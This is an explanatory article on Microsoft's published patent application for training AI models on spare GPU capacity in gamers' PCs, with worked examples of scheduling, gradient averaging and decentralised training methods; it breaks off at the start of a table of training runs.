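# Microsoft's patent application for training AI on idle gaming PCs

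## What did Microsoft apply to patent?

Microsoft applied to patent a way of training an AI model by splitting the work into small tasks and sending them to gaming PCs, laptops and phones whose graphics chips have spare capacity. A central service would check the results and use them to improve the model, and the owners of the machines might receive credits for the computing they supplied. Microsoft filed the US application, titled "Opportunistic Micro-training on Edge Devices Using Spare GPU Utilization", on 30 April 2025, and the US patent office published it on 5 November 2026 as number 2026/0349820.

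An edge device is a computer at the user's end of the network, not a server in a company's data centre. "Opportunistic" means that the work runs only when the owner's use leaves computing capacity free. *GPU-megosztással gyorsítaná az AI-t a Microsoft* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026), a short Hungarian news item, lists the applicant as Microsoft Technology Licensing, the subsidiary that holds the company's patents. 松本 (2026) gives a fuller account in *マイクロソフト、ゲーミングPCなどの“空きGPU”をAI学習に活用する特許出願*, an article for the Japanese games site Game\*Spark that links to the patent office's copy.

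### GPUs and training

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the chip that draws a game's images. A screen has millions of pixels, and much the same short calculation sets the colour of each, so a GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units that work in parallel. This also suits it to AI training, which consists largely of multiplications and additions that can run in parallel.

A current AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and fixed rules for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training adjusts the weights. The computer runs the model on example data, compares the output with the right answer, and calculates the gradient, which is the direction and size of the change in each weight that would reduce the error. It then changes every weight slightly in that direction and repeats the process with new examples.

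Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and multiplies its input by w. The weight starts at 1, and a training example pairs the input 2 with the answer 6. The output is 2, which is 4 too low, so the squared error is 16. The gradient of the squared error is 2 × (2w − 6) × 2, which is −16 at w = 1. Because the gradient is negative, raising w lowers the error. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8, which raises the output to 3.6 and reduces the squared error to 5.76. Further rounds bring w towards 3, where the error is zero. Large models repeat the same steps with billions of weights, and their gradient has an entry for each one.

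That cycle itself doesn't require a data centre. *Learning on the edge*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, describes a technique that can train a model in minutes on a microcontroller, the sort of chip that runs a household appliance. But a single GPU would take too long to train a large model, so developers divide the work. According to the newsletter Data Center Richness, thousands of chips usually run the same program on different parts of the job and stop at intervals to synchronise.

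To synchronise, the chips typically pool their gradients so that every copy of the model takes the same step. A model with one billion weights is small by present standards, but at two bytes per weight its gradient takes up 2 gigabytes, and the chips have to exchange roughly that much data repeatedly. The cabling inside a data centre can carry it in a fraction of a second, while a home connection may need minutes. A slow chip also delays all the others. Data Center Richness gives this tight synchronisation as one of the main reasons companies gather GPUs on huge single campuses.

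Complex models "usually" need exclusive use of a massive central machine, according to CHTC's *Breaking the GPU Bottleneck* (2026), a report from a computing centre at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. To loosen that requirement, the team there split training jobs into small pieces and spread them over many sites. Microsoft's application also spreads training out, but goes much further, into people's homes.

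### From filing to grant

A patent application is a request that gives the applicant no right to stop others from using the invention unless the patent office grants a patent. Under US law, the office normally publishes an application about 18 months after the filing date, whether or not an examiner has begun reviewing it.

Microsoft's dates fit that timetable to the week. Eighteen months from 30 April 2025 ended on Friday 30 October 2026, the office publishes applications on Thursdays, and the next Thursday was 5 November. This suggests that Microsoft relies on no earlier filing for this invention, since the eighteen months would then have started sooner. Another Microsoft application, for AI-generated image frames, followed the same timetable. IPQwery's *Microsoft Technology Licensing, LLC*, a page in a commercial patent database, lists it as filed on 26 December 2023, published on 26 June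 2025 and still pending after that.

Examination follows a separate schedule. An examiner compares the application with earlier patents, papers and products to decide whether the invention is new and whether it would have been obvious to a skilled engineer. The examiner often rejects the application at first. The applicant then disputes the rejection or narrows the claims, and after one or more rounds the office grants the patent, or the applicant appeals or gives up.

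A decision can take years. According to IPAuthor's tracker page *Distributed Machine Learning Model*, Microsoft filed an application in a neighbouring field in January 2023, and as of April 2026 it was still in its first round of examination, with an objection that the invention was not new. The examiner in that case takes two years and nine months on average and has granted 451 of 538 completed applications, or 84%. At that average pace, a decision on the gaming-PC application would come around the start of 2028, but this is a rough guide at best because a different examiner may well be handling it.

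TechRadar's *Microsoft patent points to a future* wrongly reported on 10 November that Microsoft "has been granted a patent". The document's publication number, 2026/0349820, is in the format the US patent office uses for published applications, which is the year followed by a seven-digit number that restarts each January. Granted patents carry a plain running number, now above twelve million, and come out on Tuesdays. 松本, writing on 16 November, still called the document an application. A grant in the few weeks since then would be very fast by the standards above, so the application is almost certainly still pending. This is an inference from the timing, which the office's status record could confirm.

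Microsoft could sue a competitor for running such a system without permission only if the patent is granted. The application is still pending, and the examiner may refuse it or allow only a much narrower version.

### Claims and description

A patent filing contains a description and a set of claims. The description explains the invention, usually with variants, optional extras and worked examples. The claims are numbered statements, and only they define what the applicant wants to stop others from doing. Patent lawyers tend to write broad descriptions because US rules forbid applicants from adding new matter after the filing date. This gives them a reason to include anything that might be useful later.

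The payments in the headlines come from the application's description. According to 松本, Microsoft gives an example in which owners earn credits in proportion to the computing their devices supply, and exchange them for free software, use of the AI model being trained, or money. 松本 also read the 20 claims and reports that none mentions rewards. This is one journalist's reading, but it is easy to check because the article links to the document containing the claims.

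The claims leave out the credits, so Microsoft has not so far put payment forward as part of what it invented. A competitor could reward gamers for their GPU time in a quite different system without falling under the current claims. The omission does not mean that Microsoft has decided against paying. A claim normally covers any system that has the features it lists, whatever else the system does, so these claims could cover a service whether or not it paid its participants. Microsoft could also still amend the claims to include the credits, since the description already mentions them.

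Microsoft would have trouble claiming the general idea of borrowing idle home computers, which is decades old. Two news articles, *Microsoft chce płacić graczom za trenowanie AI na ich kartach* (Wedelek, 2026) and *Microsoft quiere usar la potencia que tu ordenador desperdicia todos los días* (Miranda, 2026), compared the application to SETI@home, the University of California project that used volunteers' processors to search astronomical data for signs of extraterrestrial life. A patent examiner will also know of SETI@home, so any patent Microsoft gets will be for a particular way of choosing, sending out and checking the tasks.

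### How the story spread

TechRadar traced the news back through the German site PC Games Hardware and the graphics-card site VideoCardz to Patentlyze, which first flagged the application. 松本's article supports part of that chain, because its link to the patent office's copy contains a tag with VideoCardz's name.

General coverage began on 10 November, five days after the application was published. Wedelek's Polish report went up at 05:42, and by early afternoon in Europe there were also reports in Chinese, English, French and Spanish, most of them on technology sites. A day later, Miranda took the filing and publication dates from Wccftech, another hardware site, and linked to a copy of the application. Reports that draw on each other in this way are not independent confirmation, and several headlines about payment may come from a single reading of one example.

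Coverage differed on how certain that payment was. In Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Microsoft imagine rémunérer les joueurs pour faire tourner ses IA* (2026), the company only "imagines" paying players. Palacios (2026) wrote in *Microsoft plantea recompensar a los usuarios que cedan la potencia* that it was considering rewards, and Neto (2026) wrote in *Microsoft quer usar GPU dos gamers para treinar IA* that it "may" pay. Wedelek wrote that Microsoft "wants to" pay gamers. Miranda was the most definite, writing in the headline that Microsoft will pay them, but the article explains that nothing confirms the system will ever be built. IBTimes UK titled its article *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train* (2026) but wrote in the subheading that Microsoft had "yet to detail a payment scheme".

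The reports also differ on other details. Miranda lists "software libre" among the possible rewards, which in Spanish means openly licensed software that anyone can already get for free. 松本 lists software free of charge instead, probably because the English phrase "free software" can mean either. The reports also disagree about whose AI the gamers' PCs would train. TechRadar wrote that Microsoft would train "its AI", while IBTimes UK described other AI companies using the machines, with Microsoft possibly acting as a middleman.

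Some of the shorter articles described the legal status more accurately than TechRadar did. 快科技's *微软盯上了你的显卡！Windows玩家电脑除了打游戏 还得替AI打工* (2026) correctly calls the document a patent application, despite an alarming headline that says, roughly, that Windows players' computers will now have to work for AI as well as run games. HardverFokusz.hu called it a "new patent" in its summary but an application in the article itself.

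### What the filing shows about Microsoft's plans

Microsoft had announced no product or service based on the application when 松本 wrote about it on 16 November. Neither 松本 nor Miranda quotes a comment from the company, and HardverFokusz.hu says Microsoft has not given a release date or a payment rate. These accounts therefore rely on the application as their only statement from Microsoft.

The application is weak evidence that Microsoft intends to build the system, mainly because Microsoft files so many applications. IPQwery's *Microsoft Corporation* lists 218 new records for Microsoft and its subsidiaries in July 2026, 169 in August and 189 in September. Those counts include some trademarks, and the same invention can appear more than once if Microsoft files in several countries. Even if only half of the records were separate inventions, that would be more than eighty a month, which is far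 more than the number of products a company launches. A company also has good reasons to file on something it may never build. An early filing date gives it priority over a competitor with the same idea, and publication makes it harder for anyone else to patent the idea later, even if the company's own application fails.

Journalists read such filings as previews anyway. Seven weeks earlier, *Microsoft patents system to freeze games and inject ads during downtimes* (Morales, 2026) covered another Microsoft idea for gamers, who would earn credits for ad-free play by watching commercials. The question in its subheading was whether the patent was "a sign of things to come".

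Miranda presents the scheme as a way around a lack of data centres and suggests that Microsoft might use it if the current memory shortage continues. That is possible, but Microsoft filed the description in April 2025 and cannot add to it, so the application is not evidence of how the company has responded to anything that happened in the year and a half before it became public.

The application shows that people at Microsoft had worked out the idea in some detail by the spring of 2025, and that the company thought it worth the legal fees. It doesn't show that anyone there had made the idea work, since the US patent office asks for a description from which a skilled engineer could build the invention, but almost never for a working model.

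## How would the proposed system work?

In Microsoft's proposal, a central service called the coordinator would hand out small pieces of a training job, called micro-tasks. 松本 reports that the coordinator would send each micro-task to a device with suitable hardware when its GPU is likely to be free. Software would monitor the device's load and temperature while it worked and interrupt the task if either rose too high.

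The news accounts don't give a model size, a task length or a temperature limit, but they condense a long document, so the application may still include these figures. However, applicants have a reason to avoid fixed numbers, because a competitor could get around a claim that specified a limit of 80 °C by choosing 81 °C.

### Measuring what is free

According to 快科技, the system would monitor in real time how busy the GPU is, how much of its memory other data occupies, how hot it is and how much power it draws. *Un brevet de Microsoft décrit une rémunération pour l'entraînement d'IA*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, adds CPU load to the list.

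GPU utilisation alone would not show whether a PC has room for a training task. The usual figure is the share of the last second or so in which the GPU was doing any work. It doesn't count how many of the arithmetic units were busy, so a card can show 100% while most of its units are idle. It also doesn't measure free memory. A game paused in its menu may hold several gigabytes of graphics memory while barely using the processor, and a training task that needs that memory can't start. Temperature and power matter most in a laptop, where the CPU and GPU usually share fans and a battery. That may be why the system would also monitor the CPU.

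### Predicting when the owner will be away

A reading shows that the GPU is free now, but a task may need it for another half hour, so the coordinator has to estimate how long it will stay free. 松本 mentions expected free times but doesn't explain how the system would calculate them. A simple method would be to log when each device is free. If the GPU was free from 1 to 2 a.m. on 18 of the last 20 weeknights, the chance that it will be free at that time tonight is about 90%. Such a log would also show when somebody is usually home and awake, so owners would have reason to ask whether it leaves the PC.

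Tech4Gamers' *Nvidia Patents To Predict And Allocate CPU & GPU Resources In Advance* describes a related system that would build a model for each user and each application, predict how much processing the application is about to need, and reserve it in advance to reduce lag. Microsoft's system would instead have to predict whether the owner will start a demanding program at all. That is probably harder, because it depends on a person's plans rather than on how a known game behaves.

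### Splitting the job

Tasks have to be short enough to finish before the owner comes back. Suppose the owner interrupts at random, once every four hours on average. A 15-minute task then has about a 94% chance of finishing undisturbed, and a four-hour task about 37%. But each task takes time to download and return, and if the GPU does nothing during these transfers, it would spend most of its available time waiting when tasks are very short.

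The best task length balances the time lost to transfers against the work lost to interruptions. Let T be the length of a task, C the transfer time per task and M the average time between interruptions. If an interruption destroys the unfinished task, the share of time lost is roughly C/T + T/(2M). The first term is the loss from transfers, and the second is the loss from interruptions, assuming they come halfway through a task on average. The total is smallest when T = √(2CM). With five minutes of transfers per task, the best length is about 49 minutes if interruptions come every four hours and about 24 minutes if they come every hour. Engineers use the same formula to decide how often a supercomputer should save its work.

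The accounts give even less detail about what a micro-task would contain. In the simplest arrangement, every PC downloads a copy of the whole model, runs it on its own batch of examples and returns a gradient, so the model has to fit on each PC. *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (Xue, Madhyastha and colleagues, 2025) divides the calculation more finely, so that different devices work on parts of the same operation and none has to hold the whole model. A PC that drops out can then delay the others until another takes over its part. Xue and colleagues report much faster recovery from such failures than with earlier methods.

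A developer could also keep the weight updates in the data centre and send out only the work that suits home machines. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training then adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that scored well. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs*, a company blog post, describes a run in which Macs made the attempts while one data-centre GPU across an ocean adjusted the weights. The model's share of correct first answers to biomedical questions it had not trained on rose from 29% to 63%. According to Pluralis, producing the attempts often takes more than 90% of the time in this kind of training, so most of the work can leave the data centre. Each PC can also finish an attempt without waiting for the others, so an attempt fits well as a micro-task. It isn't clear from the accounts whether Microsoft had this in mind in April 2025.

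Training also needs examples, and it is unclear from the accounts who would supply them. The proposal resembles federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on data that stays with its owners. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2026) reported on a method that speeds up such privacy-preserving training by about 81% and could bring it to sensors and smartwatches. In that work, training happens on the device because the private data is there. Microsoft, according to the accounts of its application, wants to use the spare GPU, so the coordinator would most likely send the examples along with the task. No account suggests that the system would train on an owner's files, although none rules it out.

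### Matching tasks to devices

Both 松本 and 快科技 report that the coordinator would take each device's performance into account. Memory is the first constraint. One common training method uses about 16 bytes per weight to store the weight itself, its gradient and several running values. A model with one billion weights therefore needs about 16 gigabytes, plus space for intermediate results, and many gaming cards have 8 or 12. If the coordinator sent out whole models, it would have to choose small ones or leave out a large share of the PCs.

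The coordinator can also give slower machines less work. If a laptop runs at a quarter of a desktop's speed, it can get a quarter of the examples, so that both finish at about the same time.

Researchers had worked on this kind of matching for years before Microsoft filed. In 2020, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Vanderbilt University published Deep-Edge, a framework for retraining models on GPU-equipped edge devices already running delay-sensitive programs. It first measures how much a training job and the existing programs slow each other down on each device. Its scheduler then picks the devices and divides the data among them, aiming to finish retraining as early as possible without making any delay-sensitive program miss its deadline. The team tested it on a small cluster by retraining an image-recognition model.

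Deep-Edge and Microsoft's proposal take mostly the same approach of monitoring the devices, estimating the spare capacity on each and distributing the work to fit. The main difference is who controls the machines. A cluster's operator knows which programs are on it and can measure them beforehand, whereas a gamer may install a new game or unplug the PC at any time.

A later Microsoft patent, *Allocating computing resources during continuous retraining* (Ananthanarayanan, Shu and colleagues, 2022), covers how to divide computing resources between retraining a model and running it, and how to choose the training settings. For example, a traffic camera's recognition model may grow less accurate as the seasons change. Retraining it takes processing power away from today's video but improves later results, and settings that need less computing may give most of the benefit. The camera's operator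 loses the processing power but gets the improvement, whereas a gamer whose PC slows down gets nothing from the better model except the reward.

More recent work looks at larger, less orderly groups of machines. *Towards Decentralized and Sustainable* (2025) proposes training large models on the spare computing power of an "amorphous collection" of connected devices, and Xue and colleagues put much of their effort into keeping such a run going when devices fail. This is closer to Microsoft's setting than Deep-Edge's cluster is, but both papers appeared after Microsoft filed its application.

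### Running beside other programs

The reports differ on when the GPU would train AI. Wedelek writes that cards would train only when they have no other load, such as drawing graphics. 松本 writes that training would use whatever GPU capacity is free, with monitoring to limit the effect on games and other everyday use. The phrase "Spare GPU Utilization" in the application's title fits 松本's version better. 快科技's report does too, since it says the system would lower its load when the device gets busy, which implies that training would run alongside other tasks.

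An idle PC is switched on but not in use, and nearly all of its GPU is available. During light use, such as browsing or watching a film, most of the GPU's capacity is still free. By default, BOINC, the program that SETI@home's volunteers ran in the project's later years, stops GPU work when the owner touches the mouse or keyboard, even during light use, and resumes after three minutes without input.

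Sharing a GPU with a running game is even harder, because a game running at 60 images a second has to finish one every 16.7 milliseconds. If each image takes the GPU 11 milliseconds, utilisation is about 66%. A third of the GPU appears to be free, but only in gaps of 5.7 milliseconds. If a 12-millisecond training operation starts as soon as a gap opens, it runs 6.3 milliseconds into the next image's time. That image is then ready 0.6 milliseconds late, so the screen shows the old one again and the player sees a stutter, although on average the GPU had time for both jobs. GPUs can interrupt an operation partway, but saving and restoring the unfinished work also takes time.

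Unless the player limits the frame rate, many games draw as many frames as the GPU can manage, which leaves no gaps for training, so any training lowers the frame rate. A game may also suddenly need memory that a training task occupies. Moving 6 gigabytes of the task's data out of the way at 25 gigabytes a second, a realistic speed inside a good desktop, takes about a quarter of a second, or about 14 missed frames.

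Techniques for sharing a GPU between training jobs don't solve this. *Powering Multi-Task Federated Learning with Competitive GPU Resource Sharing* (2022), a paper on Microsoft Research's site, deals with several training tasks that compete for one GPU. A wait of a tenth of a second barely slows a training task, but a player notices it at once. If a game is demanding, it is safe to stop training until the player has finished.

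### Pausing and stopping

According to 松本, the system in Microsoft's application would pause or end a task if the load or temperature passed a certain level. 快科技 reports that it would slow the task down first. HardverFokusz.hu also reports protection against overheating. Modern GPUs already slow themselves when they get too hot, so the software's temperature limit would only make a difference if it were lower than the GPU's own.

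Whether an owner would tolerate such a rule depends on its details. If training pauses whenever the GPU is more than 70% busy, for example, it can easily trigger its own pause on an otherwise idle GPU, so the software has to measure the owner's programs separately. Temperature limits cause a similar problem. If training stops at 80 °C and restarts at 79 °C, the chip will cool in seconds and heat up again, so training will keep stopping and restarting and the fans will keep changing speed. Engineers normally avoid this by setting a lower restart temperature and a minimum wait.

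If the software takes a reading once a second, a newly launched game may run badly for up to a second before the training task reacts. A paused task also still occupies graphics memory unless the software copies its data elsewhere. The copy lets the task resume later where it stopped, rather than start again and lose the work so far.

The coordinator also needs a rule for how long to wait for a result, since it can't distinguish a PC whose owner is playing for twenty minutes from one that won't be back until next week. It could set a time limit and send the task to another PC when the limit runs out. PCs would repeat work unnecessarily if the limit were too short, and training would be delayed if it were too long.

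### Returning results and updating the model

When a task finishes, the PC sends its result back over the owner's home connection, which limits how large the result can be. The accounts don't describe the form of the result. Microsoft described one option in a 2023 blog post about its On-Device Training tool. For federated learning, the tool produces the differences between the old and new weights, and a server combines those from many devices. So Microsoft had software for this step two years before it filed the application.

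The earlier example of a model with a single weight shows how the coordinator combines gradients. The weight w starts at 1, and two PCs each compute a gradient without needing the other's example. One receives the input 2 with the answer 6 and returns a gradient of −16. The other receives the input 1 with the answer 3 and returns −4. The coordinator averages them to −10 and, with the same step size of 0.05, raises the weight to 1.5.

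If the second PC has a faulty chip and returns +160, the average becomes 72 and the weight drops to −2.6, further from the right value of 3 than when training began. HardverFokusz.hu says the proposed system would filter out errors and manipulation, and 快科技 says it would keep unreliable devices from harming the training. The simplest check is to give two PCs the same task and compare their answers, but this doubles the work.

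A correct result can also do harm if it arrives late. Suppose the first PC calculates its gradient of −16 and then loses its connection for several hours, while other PCs bring the weight up to 2.8. If the coordinator then applies the old gradient in full, the weight jumps to 3.6, and the squared error on that PC's own example rises from 0.16 to 1.44. The gradient was correct only for an earlier version of the model. A coordinator therefore has to discard old results or give them less influence, and no account reports which Microsoft would do.

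After the check, the coordinator could record the owner's credits, which would depend on the amount of computing supplied rather than the hours. A fast desktop might do in ten minutes what takes a laptop an hour, so hourly credits would give the laptop's owner six times as much for the same work. Tasks that a game interrupts and correct results that arrive too late are harder to credit, because the owner has paid for electricity but the coordinator has no usable result. It is unclear from the accounts whether such work would earn credits or what a credit would be worth.

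### Microsoft and outside developers as customers

Microsoft could use the system to train its own models. In that case, Microsoft would write the tasks, choose the data, own the trained models and reward the PC owners.

快科技 describes a second use, in which the system would act as an intermediary, allocating consumers' GPU capacity to outside companies. A developer would bring Microsoft a training job, much as it rents data-centre computers from a cloud provider today. Microsoft would split the job among people's PCs and return the trained model, presumably for a fee. The PC owners would deal with Microsoft and might never learn whose model they were helping to train.

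This arrangement would complicate some of the proposed terms. According to 松本, one reward is use of the AI model being trained. Microsoft can offer its own model without permission, but it would need the developer's agreement to offer anyone else's. The developer might also have to let its training data and perhaps a copy of its unfinished model go out to thousands of strangers' homes.

松本 also reports that a company could use third parties' devices if their owners gave explicit permission. This one sentence in a news article suggests, but does not establish, that a company might run the system on machines it already owns, such as office laptops overnight, and need permission only for other people's. An employer knows what is on its laptops and roughly when its staff go home, so the forecasts and the consent would both be simpler than with gamers.

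### One PC's evening

The following example combines the steps for a gaming desktop between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from Microsoft's application. Each task takes 30 minutes with the GPU at full capacity, plus five minutes for transfers. During light use by the owner, training gets half of the GPU, so a task takes an hour plus transfers. The coordinator gives up on a task two hours after sending it.

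| Time | Owner | Training system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18:00 | Browses the web | Predicts light use until 19:30, sends a task |
| 18:05 | Still browsing | Starts the task at half speed |
| 18:45 | Starts a game early | Pauses the task two-thirds of the way through and frees the graphics memory |
| 20:00 | Still playing | Reaches the two-hour limit, cancels the task and sends it to another PC |
| 21:15 | Stops playing, puts on a film | Waits ten minutes for the GPU to cool |
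| 21:25 | Watches the film | Sends a second task and runs it at half speed |
| 22:30 | Goes to bed, leaves the PC on | Receives the second result, begins full-speed tasks |
| 07:15 | Asleep | Receives the fifteenth overnight result, sends no more because the owner usually returns at 07:30 |
| 07:30 | Uses the PC again | Finds too little time for another task |
| 08:00 | Switches the PC off | Marks the PC as unavailable |

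The PC completes 16 tasks, or eight hours of full GPU work, in 14 hours. Another 20 minutes of work on the first task is wasted because the forecast was wrong by 45 minutes. If tasks had been half as long, the PC would have finished and returned one before the game began. Overnight, though, shorter tasks would have meant more transfers, reducing the GPU's training time from 7½ hours to 6¾. A coordinator with a decent forecast could send short tasks in the evening and long ones at night.

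Fifteen of the 16 tasks run while the owner is asleep, and training during light use adds only one. For this owner, a simple rule like BOINC's would have given nearly the same result with far less risk of disturbing anyone. Leaving the PC on all night matters much more than training during light use, because the PC would finish only one task if the owner switched it off at 22:30.

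## Can AI models be trained on home computers?

Home computers can train AI models, but mostly small ones. In the most relevant test so far, which ended in June 2026, volunteers helped train a model with 8.6 billion weights, and more than half of their machines had gaming cards. But those machines had far more memory and faster connections than an ordinary gaming PC.

Decentralised training means training one model on machines in many places, linked by ordinary internet connections. It is difficult on home computers because a graphics card may not have enough memory for the model, home connections upload slowly, and the machines differ in speed and can disconnect at any time. All of these problems can arise even with a model of one billion weights.

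### Memory

The usual training method needs about 16 bytes per weight. Two hold the weight itself and two hold its gradient. Four more hold a more precise copy of the weight, because many changes are too small to register in the two-byte version. The other eight hold two running averages of past gradients, which the method uses to set the size of each change. The one-billion-weight model would fill a 16 GB card, leaving no room for the calculation's intermediate results.

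Some of the data can go into the PC's main memory instead. The 8.6-billion-weight run described in *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) kept the precise copies and running averages there and used the CPU to update the weights. For the one-billion-weight model, this would leave about 4 GB on the card and move 12 GB to main memory. The run also discarded most intermediate results and recalculated them when needed, which adds roughly a third to the arithmetic. Many 8 GB cards could then take part, but a PC with 16 GB of main memory would have little left for Windows and the owner's programs.

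### Upload speed

A connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second takes more than 13 minutes to send the one-billion-weight model's 2 GB gradient.

The calculation is much quicker. Suppose the PC trains on 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in each step. This takes about 100 trillion arithmetic operations, or two seconds on a card that sustains 50 trillion a second. If the PC had to send its gradient after every step, the GPU would be working for two seconds out of every 802, or 0.25% of the time.

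Some homes have faster connections. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, puts the typical consumer upload speed at about 60 megabits per second in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). That would cut the 800 seconds to 267, which is still far too long for a two-second step. Epoch AI calculates that at this speed, training a model the size of DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion weights, would take 5,000 years if the machines exchanged full gradients after every step.

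Data centres avoid the problem because their links carry hundreds of gigabits per second, about a thousand times as much as a good internet connection, according to *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026). This lets their chips update each other several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains.

### Slow and missing machines

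Conventional training keeps all the machines synchronized, so a slow one holds up the rest, and one that drops out partway through a step can stop the whole job.

Training is interrupted in data centres too. Avraham and colleagues note that when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Meta owned the machines, so its engineers could replace a faulty GPU and restart from a saved copy of the model. If a gamer's PC went offline for a weekend, Microsoft could not replace its GPU or restart training on it.

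Home computers are also hard to reach over the internet. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), which is about pooling GPUs from many institutions, lists firewalls and incompatible software among the obstacles. Home routers also normally block incoming connections, so PCs can't easily send data directly to each other. But they can all contact a central coordinator, which is an advantage of the arrangement in Microsoft's application.

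### Exchanging updates less often

The most important remedy is to let each machine take many steps by itself before it exchanges anything. The best-known version is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Google DeepMind published in 2023. Each round goes as follows:

1. Every worker downloads the same model. A worker can be one machine or a group of machines in one place.
2. It trains this copy on its own share of the data for several hundred steps.
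3. It works out how far each weight has moved since the start of the round and sends only this difference.
4. The system averages the differences and changes the shared model in that direction. It also carries over some of the direction of earlier rounds, which worked better in tests than plain averaging.

The one-weight model and the two PCs from the previous section show why this works and what its drawback is. The weight starts at 1 and should reach 3, and each PC has its own example. If the PCs average their gradients after every step, the weight reaches 2.53 after five steps and five exchanges. If each PC takes the five steps alone, the first reaches 2.84 and the second 1.82, and averaging these weights gives 2.33 after one exchange. The result is slightly farther from 3 because each PC followed only its own example, but the PCs communicated a fifth as often.

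*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on language models with 60 to 400 million weights. In the main experiment, eight workers trained a 150-million-weight model and exchanged updates every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, where a lower score means better text prediction. Conventional training with the same computing and time reached 15.30 and needed 500 times as much communication. It reached 14.72 when run for eight times as many steps, which took eight times as long. Exchanging updates less often did only mild harm, as perplexity was 2.9% higher with an exchange every 1,000 steps than with one every 50.

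Those experiments used small models and few workers, while Microsoft would presumably want thousands of PCs. Epoch AI used *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), a later study of DiLoCo, to estimate how much less efficient training becomes as workers are added. Going from one worker to eight has about the same effect on the model as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 workers would need about six times as much computing as a data centre to produce an equally good model. This estimate extrapolates far beyond eight workers, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

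Later versions of DiLoCo reduced the time workers spend waiting for data. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), the workers exchange one part of the model at a time and keep training while the data is being sent. They still have to train at about the same speed.

A Google team that included several of the same researchers removed that requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Each worker trains at its own speed, and a central program combines whatever updates have arrived, giving more influence to workers that have processed more data. The team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so one failed roughly every 26 seconds. The system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could also drop failed machines. The resulting models, with five billion weights, scored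 about the same on benchmarks.

Two further experiments in that work are close to what Microsoft proposes. In one, extra workers came and went to imitate a day–night cycle. At the most generous setting, with sixteen workers at busy times and four at others, training took 62% of the time it took with four alone, with no loss of quality. In the other, the workers ran at different speeds. When the program combined updates as soon as any worker sent one, the resulting model had an average text score of 51.4. When the program waited briefly for more updates, the score rose to 55.3, about the same as when it waited for every worker. So a coordinator should wait briefly for slow PCs, but not for all of them.

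These experiments all ran on Google's data-centre chips, and each "worker" was a group of them. The results support the method of combining updates, but the experiments didn't test it over home connections or on gaming cards.

### Compressing the updates

A machine can also send less data in each exchange, most simply by storing each number less precisely. At 4 bits per weight instead of 16, an update for the one-billion-weight model shrinks from 2 GB to 0.5 GB, which takes 200 seconds to upload at 20 megabits per second.

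When this is combined with DiLoCo's 500 local steps, the GPU works for 1,000 seconds and then waits 200 seconds for the upload, so it is busy 83% of the time instead of 0.25%. If it trains during the upload, it hardly has to wait.

| | Update after every step | Update every 500 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 16 bits | 4 bits |
| Size of one update | 2 GB | 0.5 GB |
| Upload at 20 megabits per second | 800 seconds | 200 seconds |
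| GPU work between uploads | 2 seconds | 1,000 seconds |
| Time the GPU is busy | 0.25% | 83% |

Such a round is also about the right length for a micro-task. With an upload of 200 seconds and a download of about 40, the formula from the previous section gives a best task length of about 44 minutes if owners interrupt every four hours on average. That is enough time for about 1,300 local steps, which is within the range that Douillard and colleagues tried.

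Developers can compress much further by leaving out most of the update. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each. Each change took 14 bits, 2 for its value and 12 for its position, so each block took 896 bits. Sending the full block at the usual 32 bits per number would have taken 131,072 bits, 146 times as much. Each machine saved the changes it had not sent and added them to the next round, so small changes in the same direction eventually added up to one large enough to send.

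With this method, an update for the one-billion-weight model would be 27 megabytes, and a home connection could upload it in 11 seconds. Upload speed therefore no longer rules out home training for a model of this size. But the PC still has to hold the whole model, and compressing the updates doesn't make the model smaller.

### Splitting a model across machines

Developers can train a model that is too big for any one graphics card by splitting its layers among several machines. Each layer is one stage of the model's calculation and passes its output to the next. The first machine runs its layers and sends the output to the second, and so on until the last machine calculates the error. The machines then pass information about the error back in reverse order, and each one uses it to calculate the gradient for its own weights.

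The drawback is that machines must communicate within every step, and one missing machine breaks the chain. In *SWARM Parallelism*, Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) addressed this by placing several machines at each position and forming new chains at random. If one machine fails, the work goes through another. They trained a language model with one billion shared weights, equivalent to about 13 billion without sharing, over connections slower than 200 megabits per second. They used T4 data-centre GPUs on cloud machines that the provider could take back at any time.

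Larger models suit this method better. Doubling a layer's width doubles the data it passes on but roughly quadruples the arithmetic, so the connection has more time to send each piece of data.

Even so, there is a lot of data to send. In the model that Avraham and colleagues trained, each token has 5,120 numbers at each handover, and a passage has 4,096 tokens. At 32 bits per number, sending them all would mean 671 megabits per handover, which would take more than three seconds at 200 megabits per second. To reduce this, they designed the model so that its layers could change those numbers only in about 51 independent directions. A machine then sends 51 numbers per token, and the next machine can reconstruct the rest exactly.

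That is enough for a fast connection but barely enough for a slow one. At 20 megabits per second, the compressed handover still takes about a third of a second. The volunteers' machines typically needed 0.28 seconds for the calculation, so a GPU on such a connection would be idle much of the time. Splitting a model solves the memory problem but demands much more of the connection than DiLoCo does.

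### Training runs so far

Several companies have trained large models over the internet, but most of the results provide little evidence about gaming PCs because the participants used data-centre hardware. The table lists the main runs for which hardware or benchmark details are available.

| Run | Model size | Participants | Hardware | Training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
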